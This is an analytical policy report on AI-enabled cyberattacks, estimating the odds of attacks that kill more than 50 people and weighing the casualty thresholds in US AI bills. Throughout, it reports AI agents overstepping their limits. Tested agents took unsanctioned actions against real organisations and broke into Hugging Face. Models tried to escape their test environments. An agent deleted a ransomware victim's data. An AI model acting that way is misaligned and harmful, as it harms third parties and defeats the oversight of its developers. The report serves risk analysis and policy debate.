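No government, court or published study appears to have attributed more than 50 deaths to one cyberattack in the eleven years since hackers first cut off a region's electricity, in December 2015. The closest case is the explosion of thousands of pagers and walkie-talkies in Lebanon in September 2024, which killed dozens of people and injured thousands. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices and set them off remotely, so this was closer to a bombing than to a cyberattack.

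When something has not happened in n years, statisticians often use the "rule of three" to find the highest yearly chance that still fits the record. If the chance is p in every year, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After eleven years without a mass-death attack, the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly chance of one is 27 percent using 3/n, or 24 percent using the exact solution. This is not a best guess. It means that if the chance had been 24 percent every year, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of seeing no attack. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without, gives 1/13, or about 8 percent a year. Bringing the upper limit down to 1 percent would take about 300 years without an attack.

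The rule assumes that the chance is the same every year, that the years are independent, and that somebody would have noticed a mass-death attack. All three assumptions are doubtful, especially the last, because the 2024 attack on the Ascension hospital chain may have caused around 100 excess deaths, though nobody has measured them. If it did, the record contains one such attack, and the upper limit rises to about 36 percent a year. The limit also depends on the starting date, and counting from the Australian sewage attack of 2000 lowers it to 11 percent.

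Counting attacks instead of years gives a much smaller figure. The security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked about 1,500 extortion attacks in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* (2026), the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of a Financial Times analysis. The table applies the exact formula to several ways of counting.

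| What is counted | Number without 51 known deaths | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Years since December 2015 | 11 | 24 percent per year |
| Extortion attacks in the three periods above | 16,100 | 0.02 percent per attack, or 1 in 5,400 |
| Ransomware attacks on US hospitals, 2016–2021 | 74 | 4 percent per attack |
| Attacks run largely by AI agents in 2026, described below | about 5 | 45 percent per attack |

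Criminals were carrying out about 10,000 extortion attacks a year in 2026, so the upper limit of 1 in 5,400 per attack would mean almost two mass-death attacks a year. The limit is so loose because 16,100 attacks are only about 1.6 years' worth at that rate. Most of the victims were ordinary businesses where an outage endangers nobody, so we can learn little from them about attacks on hospitals or water plants.

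Attacks in the same campaign are not independent. The hackers who targeted more than 100 American water systems in July 2026 may have used similar methods and had similar aims throughout, so the lack of injuries is closer to one observation than to a hundred.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the sizes of smaller events to larger ones. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, compared the two approaches for solar storms as strong as the one in 1859. Laplace's rule gave a chance of about 11 percent per decade, while a curve fitted to the sizes of more recent storms gave 0.7 percent. For cyberattacks, forecasters could start from the estimated death tolls of hospital attacks and ask how many more hospitals an attack would have to hit to reach a higher toll. This uses much more information than the absence of mass deaths does, but it assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones,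 and AI might change that.

### Where AI could raise the odds

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is a useful guide to what would have to change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides attacks into steps and builds nine models of how AI affects the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the resulting harm. These effects depend on how well AI systems score on benchmark tests. The nine models indicate that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and wider in reach, but the abstract gives no probability of deaths. The same four factors can be combined into a rough formula for the question here:

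expected mass-casualty attacks per year = N × a × s × h

N is the number of groups able and willing to attack a dangerous target, a is the number of attempts each makes per year, s is the chance that an attempt disables the target, and h is the chance that disabling it harms more than 50 people. The expected number of attacks that harm more than 50 people is N × a × s × h. In an invented example with 50 groups, two attempts each per year, a 10 percent chance of success and a 0.2 percent chance that a success harms more than 50 people, the expected number is 0.02 a year, or one attack in 50 years. If AI doubles N, a and s, the increases multiply and the expected number rises eightfold to 0.16 a year, or one attack in about six years.

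There is good evidence that AI lets less experienced people attempt more. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against Mexican government bodies, including the water utility for the Monterrey area. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack* (2026) reports that the attacker seemed to have no experience with operational technology. Claude identified a system connected to the water equipment as a potentially critical target, but the attempt to get into that equipment failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* (2026) reports that Dragos, which investigated the attack, found that the models sped up known methods but did not produce new ones.

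American agencies later warned that attackers were using AI-generated malware against controllers in the energy, water and farming industries. The agencies wrote in their advisory that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*.

Restricting access to the most capable models delays this spread only briefly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

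AI could also let one group attack many places at once. Hackers can already do this, as the attack on French supermarket refrigerators showed. It reached about 250 to 300 stores on a single day, according to the retailers' figures in NPR, and nobody has shown that AI was involved. At the rates estimated above, an outage at 73 average American hospitals would mean 51 excess deaths, and an outage as broad as the supermarket attack would hit far more hospitals than that. However, hospitals do not all use one supplier's equipment, and they watch their systems more closely than shops watch their freezers.

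Speed matters because manual recovery has limited the harm in most attacks on physical systems. An agent that kept interfering at dozens of sites could prolong an outage beyond what a small staff could handle. No published account describes an agent doing this.

### Tests on simulated networks and the rating of GPT-6 Astra

AISI measures the length of cyber tasks a model can complete on its own by how long a human expert would need to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

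The institute also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. Mythos Preview completed an attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this simulation as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

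These networks were small and had no defenders, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its evidence does not show how such abilities would translate to defended real-world systems. The industrial simulation is the most relevant to deaths, but completing it is still several steps from injuring anyone, because it covers a plant's computers and leaves out the operators, laboratory samples and relief valves.

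On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the company's GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity. It was the first model to receive this rating under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules on dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

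The rating is strong evidence that Astra could raise s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, if used without safeguards. It provides little evidence about h, because OpenAI reported no tests on hospital systems, pumps or breakers and gave no casualty estimate. The company limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. It said the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though a determined user would presumably try more than once.

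Evidence conflicts on whether Astra would attack targets it had not been asked to attack, which bears on the laws' condition about human oversight. OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks along with tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). Both sets of tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so the scenarios probably explain the difference. Good behavior in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of good behavior in another.

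### Why more capable attackers may not kill more people

An AI model can find a weakness faster, but it cannot remove a water plant's physical safeguards or manual controls. The July water attacks reached many systems without a reported injury. Hammer points out in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that gas pipelines have similar protection, since federal rules require operators to rehearse manual control. Hammer's newsletter, which relies on agency documents, also says that no cyberattack has blacked out the American grid or delivered contaminated water to an American tap. That record covers only one country and consists almost entirely of attacks by people.

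A test by Frenos, a company that sells protection for industrial systems, shows how far a plan can be from an attack. In about 90 percent of attempts, three leading commercial models produced plans for attacking water and power systems that Frenos judged workable, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The models worked from information the testers supplied, and sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos said its results did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

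Most extortion groups want payment, and a dead patient brings police attention but no extra money. The Düsseldorf attackers supplied a decryption key after learning that they had hit a hospital. This restraint has limits. Mreža's *AI prvi put samostalno izvela ransomware napad* reports that an AI agent deleted a victim's data without making a copy, so payment could not have brought it back. The security company Sysdig described the case as the first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent. Military hackers do not depend on payment.

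Defenders have the same tools. Several models found and exploited critical flaws in AISI's own live systems that its staff had not known about and have since fixed. In August, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70 percent of websites. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. But systems stay vulnerable until someone installs the fix, and a hurried fix can cause an outage. Adevărul reports that American officials linked rushed software updates to disruptions of Microsoft services, air traffic and an internal network of the National Security Agency. A large software company can hire people for the extra work more easily than a small water utility can.

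Sources also disagree about how sudden the change is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that current cyber abilities follow a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump. In AISI's figures, however, at least two models appear to have run ahead of the trend. The forum still considers the risk to critical infrastructure credible. Even on a steady trend, abilities that double every few months would improve faster than most hospitals could afford to replace equipment.

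The evidence that AI makes intrusions more frequent and more successful is much stronger than the evidence that it makes each successful one deadlier. More intrusions would matter least for water systems, where physical safeguards stop most of the harm, and more for hospitals, where an outage can kill without any dangerous machine. If the Ascension attack did cause more than 50 excess deaths, there has been about one attack that deadly in eleven years, or a 9 percent chance each year. Tripling the number of attacks on hospital chains of that size would raise the yearly chance to about 24 percent, even if the attackers learned nothing new. This estimate depends on a single unmeasured death toll, and most of those attacks might still involve too much human direction to meet the legal definition.

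### Intrusions by AI agents in 2026

Several attacks in 2026 came closer to that definition because AI agents did much of the work. None of the published accounts reports a death or injury.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. The same month, agents being tested by AISI "took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. It counted 19 separate actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and said it knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

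Also in July, an attacker using AI mapped 21 connected Taiwanese government systems in about four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Some reports called the attack autonomous. Kevin Surace, a security executive, disagreed in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, because people had chosen the targets and set the objectives. A court deciding whether there was "meaningful human oversight" would also have to consider whether those choices were enough. They are human decisions, but choosing a target gives nobody a chance to stop the agent before it breaks something.

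Google said on November 16 that an attack by Russian-speaking hackers was probably the first fully automated cyberattack. The hackers had set up agents that found and exploited software flaws without human involvement, and used them against French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). Sysdig had made a similar claim about its ransomware case, but nobody has independently confirmed it. Orange Cyberdefense found no attack run entirely by AI among the incidents it analyzed, so such attacks are still rare.

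The lack of casualties is weak evidence that attacks by AI agents are safe, because the agents broke into websites, databases and government offices, where even a completely successful attack would be unlikely to kill anyone. Nobody has yet reported a successful attack by an AI agent on a hospital, a power grid or a water plant's controls.

### Forecasts

Few published forecasts cover deaths from cyberattacks alone. One exception is the question *Will a cyberattack directly cause one or more deaths in 2022?* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Its 59 forecasters put the chance at 16 percent, and it resolved as "No". But the Minnesota team estimated about one ransomware death a month among Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, so there were probably deaths in 2022 too. The word "directly" probably explains the discrepancy. When a question depends on official confirmation, its forecasts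 reflect the chance that a death will be confirmed as much as the chance that one will occur.

The forecast closest to the legal test comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in May and June. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among AI experts, 70 percent among superforecasters (people with excellent records of past predictions), and 35 percent among the public. Both expert groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a chance of about 16 to 18 percent by 2031, or 3 to 4 percent a year.

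Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The yearly figure for deaths from AI-driven cyberattacks alone must therefore be lower than 3 to 4 percent, though the survey doesn't measure how much lower. That is well under the 24 percent that the record allows, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey leaves out cyberattacks without AI and counts damage without deaths. The institute's chief executive wrote in the online discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that the institute had finished private research on AI and cybersecurity and would publish some of it.

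Other forecasts are harder to apply. An October 2025 copy of a Metaculus page showed an 80 percent chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. That forecast covers malfunctions rather than attacks, and one expensive software failure that killed no one would be enough to meet its threshold. The same page showed an 11 percent chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a major American blackout before 2028, but the forecast did not cover the number of deaths.

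Surveys about global catastrophes use much higher thresholds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which are 20,000 times and 100 times the figures in the state laws. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also includes lasting damage to institutions such as democracy. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophic cyberattack without expecting anyone to die.

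Samotsvety's forecasters put the chance of AI causing a million deaths in a single year within the next ten years at 10 percent, and individual answers ranged from 1 to 40 percent. Their table has no separate entry for cyberattacks. For judging the risk of an event with 51 casualties, such estimates are mainly useful as a warning of how widely informed people differ.

### Casualty numbers in developers' own frameworks

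AI companies also set thresholds in their published safety frameworks. Before California's law took effect, these were often higher than 50 casualties or measured something else.

| Document | Casualties | Money |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
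| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or loss |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms. Its statement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" uses this definition. A hospital attack that killed 500 people would not meet the definition, so the statement does not cover the risk of an attack with 51 casualties, the threshold in the state laws.

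OpenAI therefore published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers California's act and the European Union's code of practice. Its definition of risk includes a model materially contributing to "greater than 50 fatalities" but does not mention serious injuries. Applied literally, that wording would exclude an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 60. The definition says "including", so it leaves room for the law's broader test, but a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI's risk assessments count injuries.

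For cyberattacks, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by what they can do. The lowest covers help that is mostly available elsewhere, the middle one covers automating attacks on reasonably protected targets, and the highest repeats the test for a Critical rating. The tiers are broader than the law in that they include helping human attackers. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of cyber harm, but its framework does not include those estimates or the chance of 51 deaths the company would accept.

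xAI changed its threshold after California passed its law. The August version of its risk framework, from xAI (2025), focused on a risk of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or "cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure". The version of December 31, from xAI (2025), focuses on "Catastrophic Risk" in place of that passage. By June the framework from xAI (2026) listed offensive cyber ability among the capabilities it evaluates.

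Anthropic also covers cyber offense in its SB 53 framework and uses tiers of capability. Google DeepMind's framework sets Critical Capability Levels for cyber misuse, while Meta starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). A company can test a capability before release but can only estimate deaths. But a capability level shows only that a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, not how many patients would be inside, how long the outage would last or how well the staff would cope.

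## Choosing a legal trigger for deadly cyberattacks

The three states define catastrophic risk by a number of casualties, while developers' own frameworks mostly use capability levels. Legislators have used casualty numbers for several purposes, and whether the three states chose well depends on the purpose.

### Planning, reporting and intervention

A law can use a casualty threshold to define the risks a developer must assess and guard against, the events a developer must report, or the point at which the government may intervene by stopping a model. The three state laws use theirs almost entirely for the first purpose. Members of Congress now propose using the states' threshold for intervention, to which it is much less suited.

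A casualty estimate used for planning can be useful even if it is far off. A developer that expects an attack to kill 80 people, when the true figure would be 60, will probably take the same precautions as if it had expected 60. The estimate only needs to be accurate enough to distinguish a possible disaster from a smaller harm.

Reports are due within 72 hours or 15 days, when the number of casualties is often still unknown. King's College Hospital took a year to confirm one death. Developers' logs may show that a model escaped or that someone copied its weights, but developers are badly placed to count casualties because hospitals hold the medical records. A high casualty threshold also makes reporting much less useful, because regulators want to learn from incidents before one kills more than 50 people.

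Intervention is meant to come before the harm, so an official has to show how likely a disaster is. A casualty number measures only how bad it would be. Suppose model A has a 20 percent chance over the next year of causing an attack that kills 40 people, and model B has a 1 percent chance of causing one that kills 60. Then

expected deaths from A = 0.20 × 40 = 8

expected deaths from B = 0.01 × 60 = 0.6

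Model A is 13 times as dangerous as model B on average, but with a threshold of more than 50, the government could never stop model A and might be able to stop model B. The government also could not stop a model likely to help kill two patients in each of 100 separate hospital attacks, because no single incident would pass 50.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) sets the same casualty threshold as the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost as the states do, including "more than 50 people" and the $1 billion alternative. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan shortens the casualty threshold to "50+", which would include exactly 50 casualties, but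 the bill requires at least 51.

For cyberattacks, the federal bill's definition is wider than the states'. It covers a model that gives someone help that isn't publicly available in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon". If a gang used a model to build malware and then ran the attack itself, the federal definition could cover the case, but the states' clause on cyberattacks would not. The bill's definitions don't include "cyber weapon", so a court would have to decide whether ordinary ransomware is one.

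The bill uses the casualty number for planning and intervention but barely for reporting. Developers would have 72 hours to report stolen weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, whereas the state laws require a death or injury in both cases. They would also have to report a model that deceives them in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The bill does not define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, interprets the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, and the institute wants Congress to write that interpretation into the text.

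The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer could challenge a final order in court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million per day.

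The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", where "present or impending" describes the risk rather than the disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a model that poses a material risk today of a disaster in five years. A court would probably give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the disaster itself to be near, but the text allows the wider reading.

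The Under Secretary who would run the program could raise the bill's computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could change the casualty number. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill to widen incident reporting and to override only less strict state laws. The roundup's summary of the changes does not mention the casualty number. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so she would have to introduce the bill again.

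### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress. The bill puts the company's June proposals, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), into legislative language. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

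The draft therefore has the same casualty threshold as the FRONTIER Act but requires a judge's approval before an order is issued. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The difference in procedure matters at least as much as the threshold, because an official who may act first and defend the decision later can use uncertain evidence that a judge might not accept in advance.

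The federal government has already intervened against an AI developer without relying on a casualty clause. CNA reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. According to Baker Botts, no AI company had disclosed an incident with widespread deaths by early November. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft would not replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls. If both accounts are right, whether the draft would block another suspension like the one in June would depend on which legal power the government used.

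Cimino replied to critics that the threshold came directly from California law and did not absolve companies of liability, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz; thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

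Another proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because this power would begin only after a catastrophe, it could limit further deaths but not prevent the first ones.

### Casualty numbers that limit liability

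Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, used its casualty threshold for a very different purpose, to shield developers from liability. The bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. A developer would not have been liable for critical harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Negligence alone would not have removed this protection.

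The bill's defense would have protected developers from negligence suits only when an attack caused at least 100 casualties, so victims of smaller attacks could still have sued. In a dispute over the count, the developer would have wanted the court to include excess deaths and minor injuries, and the victims' lawyers would have wanted a short list of named people, the reverse of their usual positions.

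Illinois does not appear to have enacted SB 3444. It did adopt SB 315, a frontier AI law that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed and the state House passed unanimously, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

The FRONTIER Act contains a narrower shield of the same kind. It would make the licensed organizations that assess the largest developers immune from lawsuits over harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If an assessor carelessly approved a model that later caused 60 deaths in one cyberattack, the victims' families could not sue the assessor. The shield would not apply if the attack killed 40 people and did less than $1 billion in damage.

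### Other possible triggers

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest possible death threshold, a single death. It counts an incident as "serious" if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as does serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers up to ten days to report a death after they learn that their model was involved. The Synnovis attack would have met the casualty test, though no AI system is known to have played a part.

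The European rule doesn't require 51 casualties, but it still depends on someone tracing a death to a model, which is the slowest part of the work. It could also cover many ordinary crimes, such as a hospital attack in which a criminal used a chatbot to write the first deceptive email, but it can miss serious events that injure nobody. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that regulators should interpret the act by its purpose so that incidents like the Hugging Face attack do not go unreported.

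A lower threshold, such as ten casualties, would require developers to plan for smaller attacks too. At 0.7 extra deaths per 100 inpatients, an attack would have to disable about 14 average American hospitals to kill ten people, compared with 73 to kill 51. The lower threshold would help very little with reporting, because the ten casualties would be as hard to identify as the 51.

Prolonged loss of an essential service is much easier to measure. Its size is

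person-hours lost = people without the service × hours without it

American phone companies already report outages this way. The Federal Communications Commission requires a report if an outage lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes (15,000 user-hours). From 2018 until new rules replaced it, an EU regulation set a threshold of five million user-hours for cloud services and online marketplaces.

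Death rates from past blackouts can be used to convert such a number into expected deaths. At 10 to 20 deaths per million people per day, one million person-hours without power would cause about half a death to one death. A threshold equivalent to 51 deaths would be roughly 60 to 120 million person-hours. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused between 1.5 and 3 million person-hours of lost power, so it would pass a threshold of one million but reach at most a twentieth of the 51-death threshold.

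Legislators would need a separate scale for each service, since an hour without a hospital's records does different harm from an hour without power. A hospital trigger might be the loss of electronic records for a day at hospitals with 1,000 inpatients in total, which would cause about seven deaths at the American rate. The 2024 attack on Ascension would have met it, and the attack on 25 Romanian hospitals probably would have too. So would the two largest attacks in the Minnesota team's database. Criminals carried out all of these attacks, so the trigger would cover much ordinary crime.

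A service-loss trigger works best as a duty on operators, such as hospitals and utilities, to report outages, because the developer may not know that one has happened. Operators rarely know whether a model was involved, so investigators would then ask developers for their logs. EU cybersecurity rules already require such reports in stages, with a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

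Excess deaths, estimated by a public health agency, are the closest measure of how many people an attack on a hospital or power grid kills, but the estimates come too late to trigger a report. Puerto Rico took about eleven months to replace its death count after Hurricane Maria. Spain's daily monitoring system is much faster, but the estimate for the 2025 blackout was less than half as large over a week as over three days, so an official who had to decide at 72 hours would have seen a much higher figure than one who waited a week.

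Whether an agency could detect 50 extra deaths depends on how concentrated they are. In a city of two million, about 100 people die in two ordinary days, and that total usually varies by ten or so by chance, so 50 more would be obvious. In all of Spain, roughly 3,700 people die in three days, and the blackout study's margin of error was about 140 deaths either way. Fifty extra deaths spread across the country would fall within that margin.

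National risk planners use scales instead of a single number. The British government's 2023 National Risk Register sorts risks into five bands of impact. The middle band covers 41 to 200 deaths, so 51 deaths would count as a moderate impact. Only the top band, for more than 1,000 deaths, is called "catastrophic". Planners plot impact against likelihood on a grid, so a likely attack that kills 40 can rank above an unlikely one that kills 60. This would correct the problem with models A and B, but the grid is for ranking risks in advance and can't be used to decide within 72 hours whether something is reportable.

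Some triggers do not require casualties. The FRONTIER Act's rules on stolen weights and loss of control rely on facts the developer has. OpenAI's agents injured no one when they broke into Hugging Face, but the Canary Institute thinks the bill would have required a report. The institute also points out that the bill requires little in the report beyond the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether internal use was involved, and that it gives officials no power to demand documents.

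Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a trigger for government intervention based on a model's capabilities. On November 30 he set out five principles for legislation, one of which would let the government block a model's training or deployment when its capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests. Unlike SB 3444, the proposal would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

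Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban AI superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, their bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar repeated the call for a ban in reply to Amodei's proposal. Current models already meet the unauthorized access criterion, so a law that used it alone would cover many systems that most people wouldn't call superintelligent.

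The triggers in the table leave out the state laws' conditions about a model's contribution and human oversight. Adding those conditions would exclude most ordinary crime, but investigators would need longer to establish whether an attack met them.

| Trigger | Has a known cyberattack met it? | Can it be established within 72 hours or 15 days? | Would it sweep in ordinary crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
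| More than 50 dead or seriously injured | None by named victims; perhaps Ascension by estimate | Rarely for hospitals; probably for an explosion | Very little |
| One death | Yes, Synnovis | Seldom; Synnovis took a year | Yes, a great deal |
| Ten dead or seriously injured | Synnovis, if moderate harm counts | Seldom | Some attacks on hospitals |
| One million person-hours without power | Yes, Ukraine in 2015 | Yes, usually within a day | Little so far |
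| Records lost for a day at hospitals with 1,000 inpatients | Yes, Ascension; probably Romania | Yes | Yes, the larger ransomware attacks |
| More than 50 excess deaths, by official estimate | Perhaps Ascension; nobody has measured it | A provisional figure at best | Only the largest ransomware attacks |
| Middle band of the British risk scale | Perhaps Ascension | No; the scale is for planning | Very little |
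| Loss of control or stolen weights, without injury | Yes, Hugging Face | Yes, from the developer's logs | Only theft of weights |
| Dangerous capability without adequate safeguards | Does not depend on an attack | Yes, by testing before release | No |

### Arguments for keeping the number

A high casualty threshold limits the government's power to stop a model. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular AI systems, so any of these systems might contribute to one death somewhere. An official who could halt a model over the risk of a single death could halt any model, for any reason. Cimino made a version of this argument, writing that the power to stop a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. Anthropic had a direct interest in this point because Washington had already suspended its models once, but its competitors face the same danger.

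Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to protect the public without undermining innovation. It "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", he said in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. A threshold of 51 casualties helps to do this, since it leaves ordinary crimes and accidents to the laws that already cover them. The Canary Institute suspects that the sponsors set the thresholds as low as they thought they could get away with. It still welcomes them in its post because it sees clear rules that apply to everybody as part of a free society.

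Defenders of the definition can also answer the objection that no cyberattack has produced 51 named victims. They can reply that the definition concerns risk, and that a law about catastrophes ought to apply before the first one. This reply is convincing for planning but weaker for intervention, because a judge who has never seen such an attack will find it hard to accept that one is imminent.

When casualties are hard to count, the government can use the $1 billion property damage test instead. UnitedHealth put the cost of the 2024 ransomware attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, at around $3 billion. But much of that was lost business and response costs, which a court might not treat as property damage.

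### Arguments against keeping it

The simplest objection to a casualty threshold is that people will die in incidents that fall below it. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill or seriously injure only a few people. That is correct for the power the draft would create, but lawsuits would still be possible. Mowshowitz reports that eight states are already asking a court to stop OpenAI from further testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

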